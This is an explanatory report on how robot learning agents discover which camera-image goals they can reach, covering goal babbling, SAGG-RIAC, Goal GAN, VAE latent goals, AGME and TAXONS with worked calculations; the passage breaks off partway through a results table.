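# How agents discover which image goals they can reach

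## What does it mean for an agent to set itself an image as a goal?

Goal exploration is a family of methods in robotics and machine learning in which an agent (a robot, or a program that controls a simulated one) picks its own targets, tries to reach them and learns from what happens. The target may be a position for the robot's hand or for an object on a table. It may also be an image, which the agent reaches when its camera shows that image or one close enough to it.

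Cartoni and Baldassarre (2018), in *Autonomous discovery of the goal space to learn a parameterized skill*, simulated a simple case. An arm with three joints lies flat on a plane, and a colour camera of 50 by 50 pixels films it from above. On each trial, the agent chooses an angle between −60 and +60 degrees for each joint, the arm moves to that posture, and the camera takes a picture. After practising, the agent receives a picture of the arm in some posture and has to make the camera show the same thing.

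Each of these pictures is a list of 7,500 numbers, three colour values for each of 2,500 pixels. The observation space, S, is the set of all pictures the camera could in principle return, including television static and photographs of cathedrals. The outcome, o, is the picture the camera returns after the arm has moved. The outcomes that the arm can produce form the achievable set, O, which is a very small part of S. If each colour value has 256 levels, S holds more than 10^18,000 pictures, whereas every picture in O comes from a choice of three angles. A goal, g, is a picture that the agent tries to bring about. The agent can choose a goal outside O, but it will fail to reach it.

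The agent runs a policy π (a rule that produces its behaviour) with parameters ψ, here the three angles, and the environment returns an outcome o = env(π(ψ)). The agent has to learn the reverse mapping, from a wanted outcome to parameters that produce it, for every goal in O. It is not given O. It has only S, which follows from the camera's format, and the outcomes of its own trials so far.

### Origins in developmental robotics

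The idea of choosing an effect first and then looking for a motor command to produce it comes from developmental robotics, which models robot learning on infants. The programming notebook *Recode* credits it to a 2007 article by Oudeyer and Kaplan. Rolf, Steil and Gienger (2010), in *Goal Babbling Permits Direct Learning of Inverse Kinematics*, named it goal babbling, in contrast to motor babbling, where a robot tries random joint angles and records the results. Infants reach for things within days of birth and mostly miss, so they seem to learn reaching by trying to reach. A robot that does the same can skip most of the redundant ways of putting its hand in one place. Rolf and Steil, in *Goal Babbling*, found that an arm with 50 joints needed only marginally more practice than one with 2. Related work on intrinsically motivated goal exploration added a way of choosing among goals. In *Active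 Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, by Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), robots divided the goal space into regions and mostly practised where their results had recently been changing, for better or worse. Both lines of work relied on goal spaces that designers defined by hand, such as the position of a hand or the place where a walking robot ends up. Even these could contain impossible goals. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, give the example of a robot that may draw the goal of moving a ball by (100, 100) when the ball sits inside a 10 by 10 square.

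### Why use images at all

Someone who builds a goal space by hand must decide beforehand what will matter. For a robot facing a table of objects, the description has to change with the number and type of objects. The usual workaround was a separate program that tracked the objects in the camera image and passed on their coordinates. Péré, Sigaud and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration*, argue that the designer may not understand the robot's surroundings well enough to write such a program, or may not know what the robot can do in them.

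In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) use the observation space as the goal space. Nobody has to list objects or coordinates, and a user can later ask for anything the camera can show. In one of Cartoni and Baldassarre's other simulations, the agent pushes a disc around, and in another it changes the disc's colour by touching it at different points. Hand-chosen variables would have to change with the task, from the position of the arm's tip to the position of the disc to the point of contact, whereas a camera image works for all three.

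But images are hard to compare. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a representation of what to achieve together with a function that measures progress towards it. For hand positions, that function is a distance in centimetres. The obvious equivalent for images, the pixel-by-pixel difference, works badly because it hardly distinguishes a near miss from a large one. Except near its base, a thin arm fifteen degrees from its goal position covers almost none of the pixels it would cover at the goal, and the same is true of an arm sixty degrees away. Using images also introduces an enormous number of goals that no action can achieve, which is why drawing goals at random from S fails.

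### Two kinds of learner

Colas and colleagues divide goal-exploring agents into two groups by how they learn.

Agents of the older type keep an archive. After each trial they store the policy parameters together with the outcome. To try for a goal, the agent finds the stored outcome most similar to it and reruns those parameters with a little random noise, which produces a new outcome and a new entry. When a user later asks for a goal, Cartoni and Baldassarre's agent reruns the parameters of the nearest entry without noise. Each trial adds to the archive used for every goal, so a robot that tries to push a ball to the right and sends it left has gained an entry on pushing left. The method also needs little computing power. Forestier and colleagues ran theirs, for a real humanoid robot, on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small hobbyist computer. Colas and colleagues argue that archive learners generalise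 poorly and handle images badly unless someone preprocesses them by hand. The criticism about images seems too strong for an archive that is already dense, because pixel distance then only has to be accurate for images that are nearly alike.

The other type trains a goal-conditioned policy by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward. The archive learner picks one set of parameters and lets the movement run to its end. A goal-conditioned policy is a network that takes in the current observation and the goal at every time step, and puts out the next action. Alongside it the agent usually trains a second network, Q(s, a, g), which estimates the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, if the agent takes action a in situation s while pursuing goal g. After a step that earns reward r and leads to situation s′, training moves Q(s, a, g) towards

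r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g),

where the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′ and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The policy learns to prefer actions with a high Q. Because one network serves all goals, practice on some of them can carry over to others that the agent has never tried.

Such agents keep their past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Each step records the situation, action, result, goal and reward. Old steps remain usable because many of these algorithms are "off-policy", which means they can learn from behaviour the current policy would no longer produce.

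The replay buffer also makes hindsight relabelling possible. If the agent earns a reward only when it reaches its goal, it has little to learn from at first, because it almost never succeeds. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) give the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. The same shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right. Their algorithm stores each attempt with its original goal, and again with a goal that the attempt did reach, such as its final state, after recalculating the rewards. Relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not how the world responds to them.

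"Hindsight Experience Replay" tested relabelling on a toy problem, a row of n bits in which each action flips one bit and the goal is a random row. The agent receives −1 at every step until its row matches the goal. With 40 bits there are about a trillion rows, so an agent that acts at random will practically never receive any other reward. A standard algorithm solved the problem only up to 13 bits, but with relabelling it solved the problem up to 50.

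Relabelling has another advantage when goals are images. The substitute goal is an image the camera has actually produced, so it lies in O. However, relabelling changes only what the agent learns from an attempt after the fact. The goal for the next attempt must still come from somewhere else, and Andrychowicz and colleagues drew theirs from a given distribution. In their robot tasks, each goal was the position of an object, given as three numbers.

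### Compressing images with a variational autoencoder

To get away from pixel distance, many agents of the second kind first compress the image. The usual tool is the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. It consists of two networks. The encoder takes an image x and returns a small cloud of short vectors z, described by a mean μ and a spread σ. The decoder takes one such vector and rebuilds an image from it. The space of the short vectors is the latent space. A third ingredient, the prior p(z), is a fixed distribution over that space, normally a bell curve centred on zero in every dimension. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

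$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where q(z|x) is the encoder's cloud for the image x and p(x|z) is the decoder's distribution over images for the vector z.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The method draws a vector from the cloud, decodes it, and computes how probable the original image is under the result. To make this step trainable, it draws a random number ε and sets z = μ + σε, so that corrections can pass back through μ and σ to the encoder. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It penalises clouds that differ from the prior. With the first term alone, the encoder could spread its images across the latent space and leave wide gaps that decode to nonsense. The penalty pulls the clouds together around zero, which makes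 a random vector from the prior more likely to decode to something like the training images. Nair and colleagues multiply the penalty by an adjustable weight, β, to balance the two terms.

Their agent encodes the current image as z and the goal image as z_g, and its reward is −‖z − z_g‖, the negative distance between the two codes. This works only if the encoder gives similar codes to similar situations, which VAE training encourages but doesn't guarantee. When Nair and colleagues used an ordinary autoencoder, which lacks the probabilistic part, the distances often led to no meaningful behaviour. They also generated goals by drawing random vectors from the VAE's prior. Recent work still represents image goals with a VAE, including *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) and Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier's *Imagine Beyond!* (2025), which uses images of 82 by 82 pixels.

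### Measuring how much of the achievable set an agent has found

Coverage can mean either how much of O the agent has visited or how much of O it can reach on request. Researchers measure these two quantities differently.

Péré and colleagues measure visits. In one of their simulations an arm with seven joints moves a ball, and they divide the ball's possible positions into bins, 30 along each dimension. E(i) is the share of the agent's outcomes that fell into bin i, and A(i) is the share that would fall there if outcomes spread evenly over everything physically possible. Their KL coverage is

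$$KLC = \sum_i E(i)\,\log\frac{E(i)}{A(i)}$$

Lower scores are better, despite the measure's name. An agent with perfectly even outcomes scores zero. With K attainable bins, the score is log K if every outcome lands in the same bin and log 2 if the outcomes spread evenly over half of the bins. Repeating the same outcomes also raises the score, so an agent that reaches every bin once and then spends its remaining trials in one corner does poorly.

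Castanet and colleagues measure success coverage, the share of test goals that the agent can reach on request. They spread the test goals evenly over the true states of the environment, such as the positions in a maze, and give the agent the image of each. The agent succeeds if it gets within a set distance of the goal. They measure that distance in the maze itself, so a latent code that makes distant states look close cannot inflate the score. Cartoni and Baldassarre score their arm in much the same way, by drawing N goals at random from O and counting how many the agent reproduces closely enough.

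An agent that has knocked the ball into every part of the table but cannot do it again would score well on the range of outcomes it has produced and badly on its ability to reproduce them. The gap between the two scores is small if the agent keeps an archive of its movements and their outcomes, provided the scene resets before each trial and the same movement always has the same effect. The agent can then reproduce an outcome by repeating the movement stored with it.

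Neither score is available to the agent while it learns, because the agent gets only the pictures. To fill in A(i), Péré and colleagues had to know that the arm can move the ball anywhere within a disc of radius 1, and Castanet and colleagues needed the layout of their mazes to place the test goals. They could know these things because they used simulators.

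## Why does drawing goals at random fail when goals are images?

In the simulation by Cartoni and Baldassarre, the camera could in principle return 256^7,500 images, or about 6 × 10^18,061. If each of the arm's three joints has 100 settings, the arm has a million postures and can produce at most a million of these images. An agent that drew its goals uniformly at random from the observation space S would need about 6 × 10^18,055 draws, on average, to get one that the arm can produce.

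Accepting near misses hardly helps. Suppose a goal counts as reached when every colour value is within 25 levels of the target, about a tenth of the range either way. Each of the million pictures then covers up to 51^7,500 goals, but together they still cover less than one part in 10^5,200 of S. Nearly all the rest of S looks like television static. Cartoni and Baldassarre conclude that the agent would spend most of its time pursuing images of random pixels. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Skew-Fit*, and add that the agent cannot draw only from the valid images because it does not know at the start which images are valid.

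### Giving up early and following progress

Abandoning each goal after a few failed attempts does not help enough. If a fraction p of all goals is achievable and the agent gives up after k attempts, it makes roughly k/p attempts before it draws its first achievable goal. Even with k = 1, the agent above would fail about 10^18,055 times.

Another remedy is to favour regions of the goal space where results have been changing, as the robots of Baranes and Oudeyer did. Their algorithm is called SAGG-RIAC (Self-Adaptive Goal Generation – Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity). In their experiments with robot arms, a goal y_g is a position for the hand. The hand starts at y_start and ends the attempt at y_f, and the algorithm scores the attempt by

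$$C = -\frac{D(y_g, y_f)}{D(y_{start}, y_g)}$$

where D is distance. A score of 0 means that the hand arrived, and −1, the lowest score, means that it got no closer. For each region, the algorithm takes the last ζ goals that the agent tried there and computes

$$\text{interest} = \frac{\left|\sum_{\text{older half}} C - \sum_{\text{newer half}} C\right|}{\zeta}$$

The algorithm draws 70% of its goals from regions chosen in proportion to their interest, 20% at random from the whole space, and 10% from near the goal it has reached least well in an interesting region. Once a region contains a set number of goals, the algorithm splits it in two along one dimension, at the point that best separates high interest from low.

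If every goal in a region is visual static, older and newer attempts fail about equally, so interest stays close to zero and all regions look the same. Cartoni and Baldassarre argue that an agent must draw some achievable goals before it can notice progress on any of them, and that drawing such goals at random is practically impossible in the space of camera images.

SAGG-RIAC partly addresses this objection. Whenever the hand misses its goal, the algorithm records where it ended up as a goal fully reached, so the agent has some achievable goals from its first movement. That works well for hand positions, because the points around a reachable position are mostly reachable too. But with images, the algorithm would then draw new goals evenly from a box around the recorded pictures, and almost every point in such a box is a picture with noise added to each pixel. Cutting the box into smaller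 ones would take very long, because each cut narrows only one of 7,500 dimensions.

### Unreachable goals can help in small spaces

When goals are positions, unreachable goals often speed up exploration, so their being unreachable doesn't alone explain why random image goals fail. Péré and colleagues explain the speedup with the convex hull of the known outcomes, which in two dimensions is the shape a rubber band takes when stretched around them. A random goal in a large space usually falls outside the hull. The agent finds the nearest known outcome, which lies at or near the edge, and tries variations on the policy that produced it. Some of these variations produce outcomes slightly outside the hull, which enlarges it.

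Suppose an agent has pushed a ball up to 30 centimetres to the right and now draws the goal of moving it five metres, well off the table. The nearest entry in its archive is the 30-centimetre push. It repeats that push with some noise, and one of the variants may send the ball 32 centimetres. If one does, the agent will start from that variant for the next goal on that side. The impossible goal has still led the agent to explore in a useful direction, without measuring novelty.

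However, the goals must not lie too far out. *Recode* shows that the spread of outcomes closely follows the spread of goals. It then lets the agent set the limits by drawing goals from a rectangle 1.4 times as wide and as high as the range of outcomes so far. This assumes that a rectangle fairly approximates what the arm can reach.

Baranes and Oudeyer tested how much unreachable space a goal area can include before learning suffers. In one series of tests, simulated arms with 7, 15 or 30 joints drew goals from an area more than nine times the size of the area they could reach. With 15 or 30 joints, the arms learned to reach better even from random goals than from random joint movements. With 7 joints, random movements worked better for much of the run, and random goals caught up only at the end, because so many attempts were aimed at places outside the arm's reach. SAGG-RIAC did best in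 all cases.

In a run with the 15-joint arm, the algorithm first concentrated on a small area around the hand's resting position, then drew nearly all its goals out of reach. Its early cuts had left large regions with a thin reachable strip at one edge, which gave them good scores at first. The scores fell as failures accumulated, but the formula treats a fall as just as interesting as a rise, so the algorithm kept trying goals there. These extra attempts led to finer cuts that separated the reachable strips from the rest, and from then on most goals lay within reach. On a real eight-joint arm with poor motors, the algorithm settled inside the reachable area after 57 goals, although the goal area was about three times too large.

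SAGG-RIAC also has limits. When the goal area was 100 times too large, random goals were mostly wasted, and SAGG-RIAC was the only method that learned efficiently. It needed about 10,000 small joint movements to overtake random movement, compared with 5,000 in smaller spaces. At 400 and 900 times, it did worse than random movement. Baranes and Oudeyer concluded that a person still has to set at least rough limits. Part of the problem was that each failed attempt at a distant goal used up many small movements. For the largest spaces, they had to add a rule that ended an attempt when a few rounds of trial movements had brought the hand no closer. This worked because about one in every 100 goals drawn from a space 100 times too large is still reachable.

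### Exploring along directions

An agent can also do without a goal area. Rolf (2013), in *Goal babbling with unknown ranges*, introduced a method that neither receives nor stores a set of goals, and showed that it can find the range of achievable outcomes for a robot with up to 50 degrees of freedom. Rayyes and Steil, in *Goal Babbling with Direction Sampling for simultaneous exploration and learning*, set out how it works. The agent picks a random direction Δx and moves its target x* along it in steps of length ε:

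$$x^*_t = x^*_{t-1} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\Delta x\|}\,\Delta x$$

The hand follows the target. If their movements differ in direction by more than 90 degrees, so that (x*_t − x*_{t−1}) · (x_t − x_{t−1}) < 0, the agent takes this as a sign that it has hit a limit and chooses a new direction. It periodically returns to its starting posture to prevent drift. Few of its targets are far out of reach. Rayyes and Steil value this because unreachable targets waste time and can distort the mapping from positions to joint angles that the agent is learning.

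The method still works in three dimensions, though slowly. With it, a simulated humanoid that could lean, reach and take simplified steps discovered 6% of the reachable volume after 10,000 samples and 81% after a million.

For images, this method would fail at the stopping rule. A random direction in pixel space brightens some values and darkens others without any pattern, and no arm movement changes the image like that. The cosine of the angle between a random direction and any given change in the image is typically about 1/√7,500, or 0.012, so the angle is within about a degree of 90°. Whether it is slightly above or below 90° is random, so the agent would abandon about half of its directions at the first step and learn nothing about where its limits are.

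### A goal space with 93 dimensions

In *Modular Active Curiosity-Driven Discovery of Tool Use*, Forestier and Oudeyer tested random goals in a space between these extremes. Their simulated arm can grip two sticks, one with a magnet at the end and one with hook-and-loop tape, and each stick can drag one particular object. A cat and a dog move on their own, and the other objects are fixed or out of range. After each trial, the agent receives the positions of everything in the scene at three moments, plus the state of the gripper, for a total of 93 numbers. Forestier and Oudeyer divided the possible paths of each movable object into a million cells and counted how many the agent reached in 100,000 trials.

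| How the agent explored | Median number of cells reached |
|---|---|
| Random movements | 73 |
| Random goals in all 93 dimensions, varying the nearest stored movement | 14 |
| Random goals in all 93 dimensions, with a regression model | 245 |
| Random goals for one item at a time, varying the nearest stored movement | 415 |

The rule that pushes the hull outward in two dimensions did worse here than having no goals. In at least a quarter of cases, the object never left its starting cell. A likely reason is that a random goal combines a hand position with unrelated positions for the sticks and every object. The stored outcome that best fits this combination overall may not be one in which a stick moved an object.

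The regression model, which estimates the effect of a new movement from similar stored ones, recovered much of the loss. Drawing goals for one item at a time helped more, but it required a handmade list of which numbers describe which item, and camera images do not come with one. Forestier and Oudeyer also did not try to track progress region by region, because they considered a 93-dimensional space too large for a usable estimate.

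### Why a noise image gives no direction

When goals are images, almost all the help from unreachable goals disappears. The following calculation, which is original to this report, shows why.

Let g be a goal image whose 7,500 values are independent and evenly distributed from 0 to 255. Let a and b be two images in the archive. The agent will rerun the movement behind whichever of them has the smaller squared distance to g. Write m for a uniformly mid-grey image, with every value at 127.5. For each single value, the expected squared difference between g and a is the variance of g plus (a − m)², and the same holds for b. The variance cancels when one subtracts the two, which leaves

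$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|g-a\|^2 - \|g-b\|^2\big] = \|a-m\|^2 - \|b-m\|^2$$

If a and b show the same object in different places on a plain background, they contain the same pixel values in a different arrangement, so both are equally far from mid-grey and the expected difference is zero.

In any single draw, one of the two images is still nearer to the goal. The difference in squared distance is −2(g − m)·(a − b), which is as likely to be positive as negative. For a red disc of 100 pixels on a white background, the squared distance from a noise goal to either image is about 163 million. If the two discs do not overlap, the squared distances typically differ by about 750,000, or less than 0.5%.

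In the ball example, every goal far to the right led the agent to select its furthest push to the right. But with a noise goal, the agent is about as likely to select an image with the disc in the middle of the explored area as one with the disc at its edge, so it more or less picks an archive entry at random and varies it. This sometimes produces something new, but it doesn't steer the agent beyond the area it has already explored.

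However, noise goals favour archived images that are unlike the rest over those with many near-duplicates. Suppose 99 of 100 archived images are nearly identical and one shows the disc somewhere else. The 99 are almost equally far from any given goal, so usually either all of them are closer to it than the other image or none are. The other image is therefore the nearest in nearly half of all draws. An image at the edge of the explored area is also chosen slightly more often, because it has neighbours on only one side.

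The advantage ends once the objects no longer overlap, because moving them further apart does not increase the pixel distance. If the archived images differ in what they contain, the right-hand side of the equation is no longer zero, and the agent prefers images closer to mid-grey, whether or not they help it explore. To return to rare outcomes, an agent does better to search its archive for them directly, as Cartoni and Baldassarre's algorithm does.

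### Learning which goals are feasible

A goal-conditioned policy that is rewarded only on success does worse, because it never receives a reward for an impossible goal. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018) measured how this problem grows with the number of dimensions and proposed Goal GAN as a remedy.

Florensa and colleagues test an agent that is a point moving in a space of N dimensions. Goals may lie anywhere in a cube that runs from −5 to 5 in every dimension. In two dimensions, the point can move only from −5 to 5 along one axis and from −1 to 1 along the other, which is 20% of the square. Each further dimension allows it to move only between −0.3 and 0.3, so the feasible share is multiplied by 0.06 each time. It is 1.2% in three dimensions and about 0.00026% in six. (Florensa and colleagues give the share in six dimensions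 as 0.00023, or 0.023%, which does not match their stated measurements.) The agent earns a reward of 1 if it comes close enough to its goal. They widened this tolerance from 0.3 in two dimensions to about 0.52 in six, because distances between points grow with the number of dimensions.

Goal GAN draws goals from a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a vector of random numbers, z, into a goal. The discriminator D gives each goal a score. Training goes in rounds:

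1. The generator proposes goals. They make up two thirds of the batch, and the rest are older goals, which keep the policy from forgetting what it has learned.
2. The policy trains on the batch.
3. Every goal g receives a label y_g. The label is 1 if the policy reached the goal in between 10% and 90% of its attempts, and 0 otherwise. Since the policy tries most goals four times at most, a label of 1 in practice means that it succeeded at least once and failed at least once.
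4. The two networks train on the labelled goals.

In the last step the discriminator minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[y_g(D(g)-1)^2 + (1-y_g)(D(g)+1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[(D(G(z))+1)^2\big]$$

and the generator minimises E[D(G(z))²]. The discriminator learns to give +1 to goals of intermediate difficulty, and −1 to all other goals and to whatever the generator proposes. The generator learns to produce goals that score 0 instead of −1, which it can do by imitating the goals with label 1. An ordinary GAN trains only on examples to imitate. Florensa and colleagues added the middle term, for goals with label 0, so that the networks also learn from examples to avoid.

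This term keeps the goals in the feasible region. An infeasible goal is labeled 0 because the policy always fails at it, unless the goal lies within the tolerance of a place the point can reach. The generator then moves away from that part of the space. Goals that the policy always reaches are also labeled 0, so the generator leaves mastered areas and follows the policy outward.

Florensa and colleagues measured each method's average success over all feasible goals after 200 rounds. When goals were drawn evenly from the cube, success became poor as the number of dimensions rose. Goal GAN's success fell much less. A version that trained the generator on every attempted goal, whatever its label, also did worse as dimensions were added, which suggests that Goal GAN's advantage came from using the labels.

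Evenly drawn goals did lead to perfect scores when the agent received its distance from the goal as a penalty at every step, instead of the all-or-nothing reward. The penalty pulls the point towards the feasible place nearest to the goal even when the goal is infeasible, much as goals outside the hull pull an archive learner outward. In this experiment, infeasible goals hurt learning only when the reward gave no hint of direction. But when the same team trained a simulated four-legged robot with the distance penalty, the robot learned to stand still to avoid further penalties. The penalty would also help little with raw images, since the distance to a noise image hardly depends on where the object is.

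On the four-legged robot, Goal GAN also learned faster than SAGG-RIAC, which kept adding regions in areas it had already divided, and this slowed its expansion. The problem seems to be the regions more than the idea of following progress, because the robot learned about equally well when Florensa and colleagues kept their own generator but labelled goals by recent progress.

Florensa and colleagues chose a GAN partly because GANs can generate images, but they tested it only on goals that were coordinates. If the generator started by proposing images of static, every label would be 0 and it would have nothing to imitate. They had a milder form of this problem with coordinates, because an untrained generator was likely to propose goals that the untrained policy could not reach. To solve it, they first ran the untrained policy, collected the states it visited, and trained the generator to reproduce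 them.

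## How can an agent search outward from what it has already reached?

Goal GAN collects visited states in this way only at the start, but an agent can do so throughout training. The agent acts, records the outcome, and then varies one of the actions that produced a recorded outcome. Cartoni and Baldassarre's algorithm, Active Goal Manifold Exploration (AGME), repeats only this loop. The manifold in the name is the achievable set O. Turning a joint slightly changes the picture slightly, so the pictures an arm can produce form a continuous surface inside the observation space, with no more dimensions than the arm has joints.

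AGME needs an archive that holds at least one outcome and the policy parameters behind it. Each trial then has five steps:

1. For every outcome oᵢ in the archive, the agent finds the k nearest other outcomes and computes its mean distance to them, δᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ d(oᵢ, oⱼ).
2. It selects the outcome with the largest δ, which is the most isolated one.
3. It takes the parameters ψ stored with that outcome and adds Gaussian noise to them.
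4. It runs the policy with the new parameters, and the camera returns a picture.
5. It adds the picture and the new parameters to the archive.

The agent adds noise only to the policy parameters and never samples a goal. Whatever parameters it runs, the camera returns an achievable image. The agent uses the observation space only to measure distances between images it already has. Cartoni and Baldassarre call the outcome from step 2 the "basis goal", but the agent has already reached it and does not try to reach it again.

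Step 2 is based on a guess that undiscovered outcomes lie near known outcomes whose neighbours are far away, since there is room for others there. The agent has probably already explored the areas where known outcomes are close together.

### One round by hand

Suppose an agent pushes a 4 cm wide disc along a line, and a single parameter sets where the push ends. After six trials, the archive holds pictures of the disc at 0, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 11 cm. The table gives δ for k = 2, first in centimetres and then in pixel distance, scaled so that two pictures whose discs do not overlap are a distance of 1 apart.

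| Disc at | Distances to the two nearest | δ in cm | δ in pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 0.85 |
| 2 cm | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 cm | 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 4 cm | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 cm | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 0.85 |
| 11 cm | 5, 7 | 6.0 | 1.00 |

By either measure, the agent selects the push that ended at 11 cm. It adds noise to that push, and the disc stops at 12.5 cm. Measured in centimetres, δ is now 4.0 for the new outcome and 3.25 for the one at 11 cm, so the agent next varies the push that reached 12.5 cm, and the search moves outward. If the noise had made the disc stop at 10 cm instead, the outcome at 11 cm would have remained the most isolated, and the agent would have varied that push again.

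With pixel distance, the agent chooses differently in the second round. The discs at 11 and 12.5 cm overlap only each other, so both get a δ of 0.84. The outcomes at 0 and 6 cm get 0.85, so the agent goes back to one of those. Pixel distance stops growing once the disc has moved by its own width, so a gap of 5 cm gets the same distance as a gap of 50 cm. The agent still fills in the line, because pixel distance correctly ranks gaps narrower than the disc, but its search is less biased towards the edge.

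### Tests on arms, discs and colours

Cartoni and Baldassarre tested AGME in four simulations, using 50 by 50 pixel images and, separately, hand-picked coordinates in each. They presented the results as learning curves and superimposed snapshots. They compared AGME with skill babbling, an algorithm from Reinhart (2016) that also expands from a single known outcome.

In the first simulation, which used a flat arm with three joints, AGME improved steadily with images and gradually discovered postures across the arm's whole range. Skill babbling mostly stayed near its starting posture.

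In the second experiment, a disc lies at the centre of a square, and the agent chooses the start and end of a straight stroke. If the stroke crosses the disc, the disc moves to the end of the stroke. AGME soon reached its best performance with both images and coordinates, while skill babbling levelled off lower when it used images. Snapshots after 100, 500 and 2,000 trials show the disc positions AGME reached spreading over the whole square.

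The third simulation replaced the straight stroke with a dynamic movement primitive, a common way to describe a curved movement. A spring-like force pulls the arm to an end point while an adjustable force bends its path. The agent set the end point and ten weights for the adjustable force, and every movement began at the same place. To get the disc into the upper right corner, the arm had to go to the centre and then turn back up. AGME found such movements and again moved the disc to all parts of the square within 2,000 trials, whereas skill babbling explored very little.

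In the last simulation, the disc stays in place and changes from red to another colour, which depends on where the stroke hits it. AGME learned with images and with the coordinates of the point of contact, while skill babbling learned only with the coordinates. Pixel distance suits this task unusually well because the same pixels always change, so the distance keeps growing as the colours become less alike.

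The tests lack an important comparison with an agent that chooses its policy parameters at random. For the three-jointed arm, 2,000 random postures would already be about as dense as a grid with 9.5-degree steps in each joint. Random strokes that happen to hit the disc would also scatter it widely. The curved movements, with about a dozen parameters, are harder to find by chance. The experiments show that an archive learner can work directly on images, but without this comparison they don't show how much it gains from selecting isolated outcomes.

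### Why skill babbling stalls on images

Skill babbling keeps a regression model that maps a desired outcome to policy parameters. In each round, it picks a known outcome, adds noise to it to create nearby targets, and uses the model to predict parameters that should produce them. It also adds noise to the parameters, runs them, and trains the model on the results. This works well when outcomes are hand positions, even for simulated arms with 50 joints.

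Skill babbling has the same problem with images as SAGG-RIAC, because its new targets are known images with random noise added. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each of the 7,500 colour values, its total length is about σ√7,500, or 87σ. The disc can move in only two directions on the table, and the part of the noise that lies along the corresponding changes in the image has a length of about σ√2, or 1.4σ. That is less than 2% of the total length, so almost all of the noise moves the target off the set of achievable images.

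The regression model then has to find parameters for a picture mixed with noise, although it has trained only on clean pictures. If the noise doesn't affect its output, it returns roughly the parameters for the picture the agent already had; otherwise, its output is arbitrary. Cartoni and Baldassarre add that the model may be inaccurate at this stage anyway, and that skill babbling basically relies on noise rather than steering towards promising areas. AGME avoids the problem by adding noise where it cannot produce an impossible picture.

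### What AGME depends on

The first outcome matters because if the initial stroke misses the disc by a wide margin, all its close variants miss too, and every trial produces the same picture. All distances are then zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer one entry to another.

AGME also assumes that outcomes near each other have similar policies, which involves two conditions. First, a small change in the parameters must usually cause a small change in the outcome. Otherwise, varying an isolated entry amounts to guessing. Second, small changes to an outcome's policy must be enough to reach its undiscovered neighbours. A thin wall across the table would break the second condition, because two disc positions on either side of it look almost alike but need quite different movements. The agent could still reach the far side by varying another entry, if one of its stored movements already goes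 around the wall.

Every trial must also start from the same situation. In these simulations, the disc returned to the centre and its colour to red before each attempt. Without resets, the stored parameters would no longer determine the outcome, and an agent would have to learn a policy for getting back to a stored outcome before exploring from there.

Anything in the image that changes on its own is a more serious problem. If a dog walks past while the camera takes a picture, that picture differs from all the others and becomes the most isolated outcome. The agent reruns the movement with some noise, but the dog is gone and the new picture resembles the ordinary ones. The picture with the dog is still the most isolated, so the agent keeps selecting it until several similar pictures have accumulated. AGME does not record how often it has already tried to build on an entry. Skill babbling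 does, and it chooses a starting outcome less often the more it has used it. A count would reduce the wasted attempts, but the agent still could not tell from it that the dog is outside its control.

The simulated worlds contained no such distractors, and they were small. A disc on a table has two coordinates, so a hundred archived pictures cover its positions at ten steps per coordinate. Two discs that move independently need 10,000 pictures for the same spacing, and five need ten billion. The agent cannot generalise from fewer pictures, because it answers each request by rerunning the single nearest entry in the archive. Cartoni and Baldassarre suggest training a better regression model on the finished archive, as Forestier and colleagues did.

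### Novelty search on learned features

The isolation score in AGME matches one from novelty search, a family of evolutionary algorithms that keep policies because they do something new. Novelty search usually measures how new an outcome is in a few coordinates that a designer chose. *Unsupervised Learning and Exploration of Reachable Outcome Space* (Paolo, Laflaquière and colleagues, 2019) introduces TAXONS (Task Agnostic eXploration of Outcome spaces through Novelty and Surprise), in which an autoencoder learns the coordinates from images during the search.

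TAXONS works with a population of 100 policies. In each round it runs all of them and keeps the last camera image from each run, which has 64 by 64 pixels. The encoder reduces the image o from its 12,288 values to a code of ten numbers, E(o), and the decoder D tries to rebuild the image from the code. Each policy then has two scores:

- Its novelty is the mean distance from its code to the 15 nearest codes.
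- Its surprise is the reconstruction error, ‖o − D(E(o))‖², which tends to be large for kinds of images that the autoencoder has rarely seen.

Each round, the algorithm picks one of the two scores at random. The five best policies go into the archive with their images, and copies of them replace the five worst in the population. The algorithm then adds random noise to the policies' parameters to produce the next generation. Every 30 rounds, the autoencoder trains on the 3,000 images that the policies have produced since its last training, and the algorithm recomputes the codes of everything in the archive. Since all the training images come from the robot's own behaviour, nobody has to collect achievable images in advance.

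Paolo and colleagues tried TAXONS on a two-wheeled robot in a maze, a four-legged "ant" on a square floor, and a simulated seven-joint Kuka arm that pushes a cube across a table. To measure coverage, they divided the possible positions of the robot or the cube into a 50-by-50 grid and counted the cells that the archived policies reached. They ran every method 20 times. As an upper bound, they used ordinary novelty search with access to the true position.

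| Environment | TAXONS, from images | Novelty search, from true positions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.0% | 73.0% | 0.90 |
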